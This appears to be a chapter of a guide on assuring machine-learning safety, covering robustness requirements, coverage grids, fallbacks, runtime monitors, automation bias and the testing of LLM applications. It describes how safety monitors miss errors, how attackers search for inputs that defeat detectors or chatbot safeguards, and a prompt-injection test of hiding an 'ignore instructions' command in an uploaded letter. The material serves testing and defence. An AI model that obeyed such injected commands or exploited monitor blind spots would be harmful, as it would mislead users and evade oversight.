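AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring the safety of machine learning components, separates performance requirements from robustness requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a stop sign detector. The performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines precision, recall and how well the detector locates the sign. The robustness requirement is that the detector achieves at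 least 0.90 over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The separation lets specialists in weather or cameras work on the ranges without revisiting the target. But "over" is ambiguous. If it means the average over all the conditions must reach 0.90, the detector can meet the requirement and still fail in fog. If it means every combination must reach 0.90, the requirement is far stricter and much more expensive to test.

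Shahbeigi and colleagues, whose lane-keeping targets came up earlier, reject the separation. They attach each set of performance targets to one or more partial operational domains, which are named parts of the operating domain, such as a highway in sunshine. Together, these parts must cover all the conditions that matter to the model. Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement for stop signs is similar, since it is also a performance target with conditions attached. Naming the parts removes the ambiguity about averages and lets a team set a stricter target where a miss would do more harm.

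Pai takes a third position, drawn from guidelines for conventional airborne software, which treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. Pai argues that if a model is fragile, its operating domain, or how often the inputs in it occur, was likewise defined inadequately. The definition should include abnormal and extreme inputs as well as normal ones. Pai proposes dividing the no-entry sign detector's permitted error rate of 0.124 per image between failures of robustness and other failures, but leaves the details to future work.

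This makes it harder to dismiss a snow-covered sign as someone else's responsibility. But each share is still an average. If snow hides the sign on 1% of approaches, this uses up only about 0.01 of the 0.124, yet the system misses signs at 50 times the permitted rate. Defining the domain fully may also be impossible. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often choose a learned model because they cannot fully specify its operating domain, and that the domain's boundaries for the whole system do not always match those in the data. For example, a depot manager may think of rain as one condition, while the camera's pictures show drops on the lens, reflections on the road and people under umbrellas.

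Named partial domains are the most practical of the three for a table of hazards, because a reviewer can ask for evidence for each one. Pai's rule is useful when no named partial domain covers a failure, since the team then has to correct both the model and the description of the domain.

### Building and merging partial domains

Shahbeigi and colleagues arrange conditions as a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. The team starts with one simple partial domain, such as a highway in sunshine, and derives performance targets for it. It then changes one condition that could affect the model, for example from sun to rain, to create a second partial domain. Merging the two gives a tree with both sun and rain under "weather". The team repeats this until the merged tree covers every condition relevant to the model, and revises the tree and the targets if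 it finds a condition it overlooked. The lane-keeping study derives targets only for its starting domain, so it does not show how the targets would change in rain.

Merging can also make coverage look more complete than it is. Suppose a team tests the vans on a dry day, a wet day and a dry night. A merged tree that lists "day, night" and "dry, wet" appears to cover a wet night, which nobody has tested. The team has to record which combinations it tested as well as the separate values.

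To limit the work, engineers and safety experts leave out conditions that do not affect the model, and record what they left out. They can easily disagree about which conditions matter. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that ambient temperature may not matter for detecting lanes, but *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's images.

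### Situation coverage

That second paper uses situation coverage. A team lists the relevant factors, gives each a few possible states, and enumerates the combinations, each of which is a situation. Coverage is the share of these situations that the tests include.

Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, illustrate the method with a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. They define each situation by whether the vehicle is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is present. These four yes/no factors give 2^4, or 16, situations. They then assign each situation probabilities for what happens at the next step. For example, when nothing is nearby, the vehicle has an 85% chance of staying in that situation, a 5% chance of meeting another robot, a 3% chance of meeting a person, a 6% chance of going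 through a door and a 1% chance of failing.

A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of a failure in fewer than ten steps from each starting situation. The results range from 11% to 44%.

| Starting situation (no door) | Chance of failure in fewer than ten steps |
|---|---|
| Another robot | 44% |
| A person | 37% |
| Nothing nearby | 20% |
| An obstacle, a person and another robot | 11% |

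In this model, the number of complications is a poor guide to the risk, and averaging over the situations would hide a fourfold difference. The researchers group all failures together, so scraping a shelf counts the same as hitting a person, but they note that others could separate the types of failure.

The results include only 12 of the 16 situations. Proma and colleagues assume that the other four, which all combine a door with an obstacle, never came up in testing, and they drop them from the model. They acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous situations. The gap is unfortunate here because, under their own safety requirements, the vehicle must slow down at doorways. It would be safer to keep untested situations in the grid, mark them as untested, and restrict the vehicle until somebody has tested them.

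High coverage can also mislead, because random behaviour can fill many cells of a grid without producing the encounters that cause accidents on real roads. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) found that agents behaving at random covered more situations than agents with better decision-making when there were few agents in the simulation, but covered fewer when there were five.

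The camera paper proposes a larger grid but does not test a model on it. It begins with an existing list of thirty factors that can degrade a camera, removes those that do not affect the content of an image, and assigns states to the rest. A scratch on the lens, for example, may be absent, low or high. Experts also record which factors tend to occur together, so that they can remove impossible combinations. Five groups of factors produce separate grids:

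| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row of a grid becomes the context for a performance requirement, such as identifying pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The five grids have 252 rows in all, which is manageable, but no row combines a scratched lens with low light, because those factors are in different groups. If every row could occur with every row of the other grids, there would be 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million, situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

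### Choosing what to vary

A general list of factors can leave out an important one. The camera paper excludes faults that only slow the camera or make it drop images, because they do not alter the remaining images. But such a fault is serious for the no-entry signs, because the system needs six detections among 12 images. A camera that drops every second image supplies only six, so the detector must recognise the sign in all of them. With a recall of 0.9 and independent errors, it would succeed only 53% of the time.

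Standard robustness tests for images have a related weakness. They typically add blur, random noise, rotation or compression, which any team can apply to any collection of pictures. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about most assessments of algorithms, which audit general properties of a system without considering the conditions of use. A better starting point is an entry in the list of risks, such as a child who steps out and is not detected in time. The team follows the chain from the child to the brakes and asks what could vary at each point:

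- The child may be small, wear a dark coat, carry an umbrella or emerge from behind a parked car.
- On a December afternoon, the sun may be low enough to shine straight into the camera.
- The lens may be muddy or scratched, and the camera may drop images.
- The road may be wet.

A wet road changes the target even though it does not affect the detector directly. If the brakes slow the van by 5 metres per second every second instead of 7, its stopping distance at 50 km/h grows from about 21 metres to about 26. The detector must then recognise the child from farther away, in weather that also makes the child harder to see. A team that tested the detector in rain but kept the dry-road distance would set too easy a target.

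For the sepsis program, the variations might be a late blood result, a missing temperature reading or a new analyser that reports in different units. Rotating or blurring an image would be irrelevant.

Some variations in a test question should change the correct answer. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the altered detail. A benefits chatbot that always gives the usual deadline would look perfectly robust if testers only reworded the question. Testers also need pairs of questions in which one small fact, such as the date of a decision letter, changes the deadline.

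Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations. Paterson and colleagues give rain, fog and glare four states each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage three each:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 independent tests without a miss, so showing this for every combination of conditions would take about 102,000 tests. Varying one condition at a time requires only 16 situations, including the normal one, but cannot reveal a detector that works in rain and in darkness but fails when it is raining in the dark. A compromise is to test the 109 situations with at most two unusual conditions, which would take about 6,400 tests.

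The team can then add combinations of three or more conditions where the hazard requires them. Rain, darkness and glare from oncoming headlights often occur together on a winter evening, so the vans will encounter that combination even if the budget allows only a few tests. If the team cannot test it, the depot can keep the vans off the school route on winter evenings.

### When someone chooses the inputs

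All these methods assume that nobody is trying to cause a failure. A failure rate like Pai's depends on how often each input occurs, and an attacker can change that. Suppose that one in a million images from ordinary traffic makes the vans' detector overlook a pedestrian. If somebody finds a pattern that has this effect and prints it on a poster, the failure rate in front of that poster may be close to 100%, although the detector has not changed. Pai's derivation avoids the problem by assuming that the processing before the detector introduces no adversarial changes.

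The attacker's search may not take long. If each new pattern independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 patterns has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. An attacker who learns from each attempt will probably need fewer tries, and can then reuse the successful pattern repeatedly. The same applies to someone searching for a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards.

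The camera paper lists malicious attacks as a single factor in its table, either true or false. An engineer cannot test against "true" unless the requirement states the attacker's access, skill, time and number of attempts. For the vans, the requirement might be that two specialists with a copy of the detector, a colour printer and ten working days cannot make a van ignore a pedestrian on a test track. If they fail, a stronger team might still succeed, so the result is evidence only about attackers with similar skill and resources. It does not give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

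The hazard again determines which attacks to try. A pattern on a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector mainly endangers the wearer, who has little reason to use it. A poster at a bus stop that makes passing vans brake hard endangers the people driving behind them, and the person who put it up does not have to be there.

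## Fallbacks for when the system is wrong, unsure or unavailable

Testing can't cover every situation, so a system will sometimes fail in use, and each hazard needs a fallback. This requires a trigger, a safe state, and enough time to reach that state. If mud covers the camera that a van's automatic braking relies on, the trigger might be a program detecting that the picture has stopped changing, and the safe state might be the van parked at the kerb. If detection takes five seconds and the driver needs another 25 to park, the van goes 30 seconds without automatic braking.

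That may be tolerable if the driver is watching the road. But a van travelling at 50 km/h would reach a child who steps out 21 metres ahead in 1.5 seconds, so the same fallback would be useless if the detector missed the child. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored condition a decision rule, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to resolve the event.

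### Kinds of fallback

| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | A program that reads heart tracings gives no result for a blurred one | The patient still needs a diagnosis from somebody |
| Handing over to a person | A car asks its driver to take the wheel | The driver may be slow or confused |
| Switching to a simpler system | A robot goes from learned control to a slow, fixed routine | The switch may come too late for the simpler system to cope |
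| Duplicate channel | A radar detector runs alongside the camera | Both may fail for the same reason |
| Stopping | A warehouse vehicle halts | Stopping can itself be dangerous |

A chatbot that refuses a question is also abstaining.

A simplex architecture is one way of switching to a simpler system. A complex controller, which may be a learned model that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. Engineers have proved that a simple backup controller keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of conditions. A switching program hands control to the backup before the machine leaves that range. For example, a simple braking controller for the vans can prevent a collision at 50 km/h only if it takes over at least 21 metres from the obstacle.

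A simplex design lets the learned model make any mistake without causing the hazard, as long as the switching program has the obstacle's correct position. If that position comes only from the learned detector, the simple controller won't brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for vision tasks. A simplex design for the vans would therefore need something like radar to measure distances independently. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) similarly recommends that a fallback be simple, independent and validated in advance, and that it aim for safety or a minimum service instead of full performance.

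If two duplicate channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the system still needs a safe state. With three channels, the system can follow the majority, but two that share a fault will outvote the one that works.

*ARC-2* (2026) treats stopping as a risk decision like any other. For example, a robot that is lifting a patient should return the patient to a supported position before handing over to an operator. Restarting also needs its own rule. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes removing the immediate hazard from restoring the conditions for the task. For example, a van's camera feed may have come back while mud still covers half the lens.

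### How many failures remain

Suppose a system is wrong on a share e of its cases. The trigger catches a share c of those errors, and the fallback fails in a share f of the cases that the trigger catches. The errors that nobody catches make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and those that the fallback fails to put right make up e × c × f. The remaining failure rate is the sum of the two:

e[(1 − c) + cf]

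A hypothetical program reads 10,000 heart tracings a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and sends doubtful ones to a doctor. If the trigger for referral catches 90% of the 100 errors, the doctor sees 90 and gets 5% of them, or 4.5, wrong. Adding the ten uncaught errors gives 14.5 failures a day, or 0.145% of tracings. A doctor who never made a mistake would still leave the ten uncaught errors, or 0.1%. Raising the catch rate to 95% with the ordinary doctor leaves 9.75 failures, so a modest improvement in the trigger prevents slightly more failures than a perfect fallback.

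The trigger will also fire on some correct readings. If it fires on 2% of them, the doctor will get about 200 needless handovers a day. This brings the daily total to about 290 tracings, fewer than a third of which were misread. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes more than 14 hours, including ten hours on readings that needed no correction.

The formula leaves out the harm that needless handovers can do. If the doctor also gets 5% of those 200 wrong, that adds ten errors that the program would not have made, and the daily total rises from 14.5 to about 24.5. The complete formula is:

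e[(1 − c) + cf] + (1 − e)ag

Here a is the rate of false triggers and g is the fallback's failure rate on cases that the system got right. These cases may be easier than the ones it got wrong, so g may be lower than f.

A more sensitive trigger catches more errors but also sends the doctor more tracings, and the extra work can tire the doctor and lead to more mistakes. During an outage, all 10,000 tracings need a reader at once. A rota planned for 290 a day cannot handle that, so the hospital needs a separate plan for outages, such as reading only the urgent tracings until the program is running again. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted organisations to test their fallback plans, and the test should include the busiest day the plan has to cover.

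### Triggers that miss the worst failures

A timer that raises an alarm when results stop arriving can detect an outage but not a wrong output. To catch wrong outputs, a team can use the confidence score that many models attach to each output and send everything below a cut-off to a person. However, neural networks often give high scores to wrong outputs. If 30 of the 100 wrong heart readings score above 0.99, a cut-off of 0.99 can catch at most 70.

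Another option is to check whether the input is unfamiliar. The study of runtime monitoring tested three monitors on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle lie within the operating domain. The second compares the brightness, colour saturation, detail and edges of each image with those of the training images. The third compares signals inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

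| Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

According to the study, the monitors complement one another, since all three together catch nearly half the errors. But the first two reject wrong and correct outputs at almost the same rate, which is close to what rejecting images at random would achieve. With all three running, the network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept. The position monitor is meant to enforce the operating domain, so some of its rejections are proper even when the network was right.

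When the researchers then added heavy noise to the images, the network failed on 81.6% of them. The monitor that reads the network's internal signals caught only 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the outputs that were still correct. This is probably because the monitor examines the signals behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing.

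A monitor is dangerous to rely on if it fails under the same conditions as the model. On ordinary images, the internal monitor let through about 16 errors per 100 images. Under heavy noise it let through 77, because the model made more errors and the monitor caught a smaller share of them. A team that measures c in good conditions and uses that value in the formula will badly underestimate the failures in poor ones.

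The image-property monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. Rejecting every image is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to find the runway. Under a moderate blur, like that of frosted glass, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors. Each monitor therefore needs testing against the conditions in the list of hazards.

### What conformal methods guarantee

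Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the correct one. The team first runs the model on calibration cases with known answers and scores how badly each correct answer fits the model's output. For a 95% guarantee with 999 calibration cases, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct answer, however poor the model is. A sepsis program could act when the set holds one answer and call a doctor when it holds both "sepsis" and "no sepsis".

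The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the program that never raised an alarm would meet it by always giving the set "no sepsis". Calibrating separately on patients with sepsis solves this, if the hospital has enough such patients.

The definite answers can also be wrong more than 5% of the time. A set with both answers is never wrong, so if 60% of patients get one, all the permitted errors can fall on the other 40%, and up to 12.5% of the definite answers could be wrong. If the ward buys a new blood analyser, new patients no longer resemble the calibration cases and the guarantee no longer holds, quite possibly without any sign on the screen.

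### When a doctor is the fallback

People often assume that a person who receives a case from an abstaining system decides it as well as they would have without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided on treatment for nine patients, based on real cases, with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. Three of the other six cases included predictions chosen for withholding. For these, 125 clinicians still saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the withheld ones. The predictions chosen for withholding were all the wrong ones and a few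 correct ones, so the system chose when to abstain far better than any real system does.

| Decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, unneeded treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the difference in overall accuracy was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had. Experience might explain this gap, but the experienced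 group also included more physicians. The study was an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

In the formula, a 45% failure rate after deferral would raise the remaining failures from 0.145% to 0.505%. Respiratory failure is a harder task than most, so the 45% rate does not apply to heart tracings, but it shows how much the remaining failures can depend on f. A team has to measure f with people who know that the system has abstained.

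People do worse when they have to spot an error without a trigger to warn them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

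*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a pathology experiment. Experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher when only the expert was right. Giving their own estimate first may still have made the experts less likely to follow wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger.

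The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work. More errors will therefore get through if accepting an output takes one click but correcting it means filling in a six-field form.

### When a driver is the fallback

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control from an automated car. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average driver would give them too little time to take over.

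Takeover time ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which is well before the danger is over. The time budget, from the request to the point where the system reaches its limit, therefore has to include a buffer. Researchers often allow seven seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 233 metres. Liang and colleagues calculated from published recommendations that the average buffer was 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This may still be too little, because in eight of the 11 studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and a longer one might have done better. But if the request comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and take it for a false alarm.

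Simulator experiments probably overestimate how well drivers take over from automation. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a design in which each participant gets nine takeover requests, each within a minute of switching to automated driving. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes an experiment that gave drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over and showed them a countdown. Someone who has watched a film for two hours on a motorway is less prepared than these participants. A UNECE regulation on automated lane keeping at least requires the car to switch off its entertainment displays when it asks the driver to take over.

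Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead studied takeovers recorded on real roads, in cars with driver assistance where the driver is supposed to be watching the whole time. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so the driver also triggered the takeover.

They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Some of this is to be expected, since the car keeps closing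 until the brakes take effect. Nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed on. The practical lesson is to keep collision-avoidance braking active while the driver takes control.

A driver can be a good fallback when fog thickens over several minutes, but even a driver who takes over in an average time would act too late for the child 21 metres ahead. Any handover also needs a second fallback in case nobody responds. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot to remain in a safe state if the transfer fails.

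### An aircraft in flight

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its only lasting safe state is on the ground. If a runway detector fails during an approach, the crew can break off the landing and climb away, then try again with other instruments or fly to another airport. These steps give the crew more time, but only as much as the remaining fuel allows.

The approach in the runway study starts 3 nautical miles from the runway and ends 0.08 nautical miles from it. At a typical airliner's speed of about 70 metres a second, that takes 77 seconds and leaves two seconds before the runway, so triggering the fallback early is far more useful than triggering it late. But the three monitors together rejected 41% of all images, and an aircraft that climbed away at every rejection would never land. The designers would need to base the trigger on a run of rejected images, such as three seconds without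 a usable one. The second channel should work without sight, as a radio landing system does, because fog that hides the runway from the camera also hides it from the pilots.

### A vehicle in a live traffic lane

A stopped car is safe in a car park but may not be on a motorway. The usual fallback is to pull over, but that can also be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian across a street because its software misclassified the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed still. The fallback relied on the same faulty perception that had made a fallback necessary. A safer rule would be for the car to stay still after any possible impact until a person has confirmed that nobody is near the wheels, even if this blocks the lane for several minutes.

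A fallback can also fail because the car has run out of energy. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. A car with an empty battery cannot reach the kerb, so the fallback has to start while the car still has enough charge to get off the road in heavy traffic. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script. A general trigger, such as no progress for a minute, would cover some of those.

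A successful fallback is hard to define, as the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles show. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineering association SAE pointed out in its *ADS* (2026) that the draft neither defined an unsafe place to stop nor required manufacturers to report stopping in one. An operator that counts every completed stop as a success would learn nothing about cars left in a live lane, so it should record where each car stopped and what happened around it.

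### A patient who cannot wait

If the program abstains, a patient in respiratory failure remains in danger because they get no treatment until somebody acts. The extra missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found are especially worrying here, since leaving out a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

The team can choose a default action by comparing the two harms. If p is the probability that the patient needs the treatment, D the harm of delaying it and T the harm of giving it needlessly, then treating at once does less expected harm when:

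p > T ÷ (T + D)

If delay is nine times as harmful as needless treatment, the doctor should start treatment whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 10% and review it when more results arrive. The on-screen message could then state that nobody has yet assessed the patient for pneumonia and name the doctor who must do so. After 15 minutes, a second doctor could be called. Some patients will get antibiotics they did not need, and these cases count against the separate limit for that risk.

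## Applications built on language models

An application built on a large language model (LLM) has more places where an error can start than the program that reads heart tracings, which is a single model with one output to check. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the Starter Kit, describes the usual parts. An input filter screens the user's question. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. A retrieval component searches a collection of documents and passes relevant pages to the model (retrieval-augmented generation). An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Some applications also give the model tools, such as a web search or access to a database.

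Testing the model alone leaves all of these out. Suppose the model in a benefits chatbot answers correctly 97% of the time when it has the right page. Retrieval finds that page for 95% of questions, and the filters wrongly block 2% of good exchanges. If these failures are independent and the model can't answer without the page, the share of claimants who get a correct answer is:

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 90%

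The model has an error rate of 3%, but the application fails 10% of the time. Even with a perfect model, only 93% of the application's answers would be correct.

An application can also be safer than its model, for example when an output filter stops a harmful reply. The testing company Resaro reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass tests for hallucination (made-up or incorrect output) in one system and fail them in another, depending on the subject and the structure of the prompt.

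### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and the firms had to test the whole application. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person in the workflow.

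Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it, then picked some to test in the time available. Some, such as Standard Chartered Bank, began with a broad list of AI risks and rated each for their own use. Others, such as Changi Airport, began by asking what mattered to the people affected. The foundation considers the second approach faster but notes that the deployer may have to justify its choices later. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were concerns in nine each.

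The foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* matches several of these risks to metrics. The table adds a control for each one. Controls labeled "possible" are only illustrations.

| Application | Risk | Metric | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital report summaries (Changi General Hospital) | A wrong fact leads to a wrong follow-up date | Share of facts and recommendations that match an expert's | Send doubtful facts to a person (suggested in the case study) |
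| Investment emails (Standard Chartered) | An email contradicts the client's data or makes a forbidden promise | Rates of invented and contradictory statements, and share of the bank's requirements met | The client's relationship manager reviews the draft (in place) |
| Candidate screening (MIND Interview) | The tool unfairly rejects people of one sex or race | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together | Recruiters decide without the tool's scores if a ratio falls below a set limit (possible) |
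| Airport assistant (Changi Airport) | The assistant refuses a question it should answer | Share of refusals that were unwarranted | Loosen the input filter, then repeat the tests for harmful content (possible) |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant (Tookitaki) | A case report has a wrong amount, date or name | Precision and recall for these details | A program compares each amount and date with the case file (possible) |

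An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Calculating it for sex and race together can expose bias that the separate ratios hide. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women from one ethnic group pass the screening, while 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women pass from another. Men and women pass at the same overall rate, as do the two ethnic groups, so both separate ratios are 1. But the ratio for women from the first group, compared with men from the same group, is only 0.67.

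Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data. Testers simulated unusual but innocent use of ten applications, and they tested nine applications with data made for each application's particular use. They tested seven by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. They used standard benchmarks for only five, mostly to test for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents. Fourteen testers used language models to judge the outputs and 13 used people; many used both.

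Neither IMDA nor the foundation asked for the test results. The pilot is therefore evidence of how organisations test their applications, but not of how often the applications fail. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 more cases from 2026, some of which involve agents.

### Changi General Hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the accompanying tissue analysis reports. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric. It wanted to use the application at scale without someone checking every summary, but doubted that the metric was reliable enough.

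A general score for summaries can give every statement equal weight. A summary with 19 correct statements and one incorrect statement, the number of polyps, would score 95%, even though that error might delay the patient's follow-up by years.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the testing firm SoftServe therefore split the evaluation into steps. The hospital first changed its prompt so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. Experts at the hospital supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports, and SoftServe wrote the guidelines as rules in a computer program. It designed five tests:

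- Test A compares the application's facts with the experts' facts.
- Test B compares its recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- Test C looks for contradictions among the facts, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) when the count is zero.
- Test D checks whether the recommendation follows from the application's own facts under the programmed rules.
- Test E checks the experts' answers for contradictions. The team did not run it during the pilot.

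The accuracy figures are confidential, but the case study reports that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a simplified guideline recommends a return visit in three years for patients with at least one large polyp or five or more small ones. A patient has six polyps, one of them large, and the application counts only four. It still recommends three years because of the large polyp. For a patient with six small polyps, the same counting error would delay the next examination. A team that checked only the recommendations would pass the first patient's report and miss the error that could endanger the second.

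Together, the tests help to locate a fault:

| Facts correct (A) | Recommendation correct (B) | Recommendation follows from the facts (D) | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The application misread the report but happened to recommend the right date |
| No | No | Yes | The application misread the report and then applied the guidelines properly |
| Yes | No | No | The application misapplied the guidelines |
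| Yes | No | Yes | The programmed rules or the expert's answer may be wrong |

The situation in the last row could realistically occur, since SoftServe found a few unusual cases that its rules did not cover. Test E would have checked the experts' answers for similar problems.

The case study also reports that extracting one fact at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. However, it describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference set, so they would count as correct by definition. The hospital would need to compare the results of both methods with an expert's reading of new reports.

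The case study reports only one change to the application, the new prompt format. It also proposes attaching a confidence score to each fact, showing the phrase in the report that supports the fact, and giving the model more examples of medical abbreviations. Showing the phrase is probably the most useful, because a doctor can compare "8mm sessile" with the recorded size in a few seconds. Running the programmed rules during everyday use would be harder, because the hospital's platform does not support them directly.

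The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, but 100 reports are too few for the hospital's purpose. Even if all 100 recommendations had been correct, the hospital could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are wrong. With 5,000 reports a year, up to 150 follow-up dates could be wrong. Checking 1,000 reports and finding no errors would reduce that limit to about 15. The individual facts also need to be very reliable. If each is correct 97% of the time and errors are independent, all eight are correct in only 78% of reports (0.97^8).

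### Five risks and their tests

IMDA's Starter Kit covers five risks. For each, it recommends testing the application's outputs first and then the parts most likely to be responsible for failures. For a benefits chatbot, the tests might be:

| Risk | Output tests | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask for deadlines with known answers, and ask about subjects outside its remit | Retrieval |
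| Bias in decision making | Compare outcomes between groups, and change one personal detail to see whether the answer changes | Model, system prompt, input filter |
| Undesirable content | Try to provoke abuse or illegal advice, and check that ordinary questions still get answers | Both filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Try to obtain another claimant's address, and check that claimants can still get their own records | Both filters, system prompt |
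| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions, and hide the same command in an uploaded letter | Both filters, system prompt |

An employer needs both tests for bias because they can give different results. Changing only "Ms" to "Mr" in a job application won't reveal that the system marks down career breaks, which more women take. Comparing outcomes between men and women could reveal this, but some of the difference might come from relevant qualifications.

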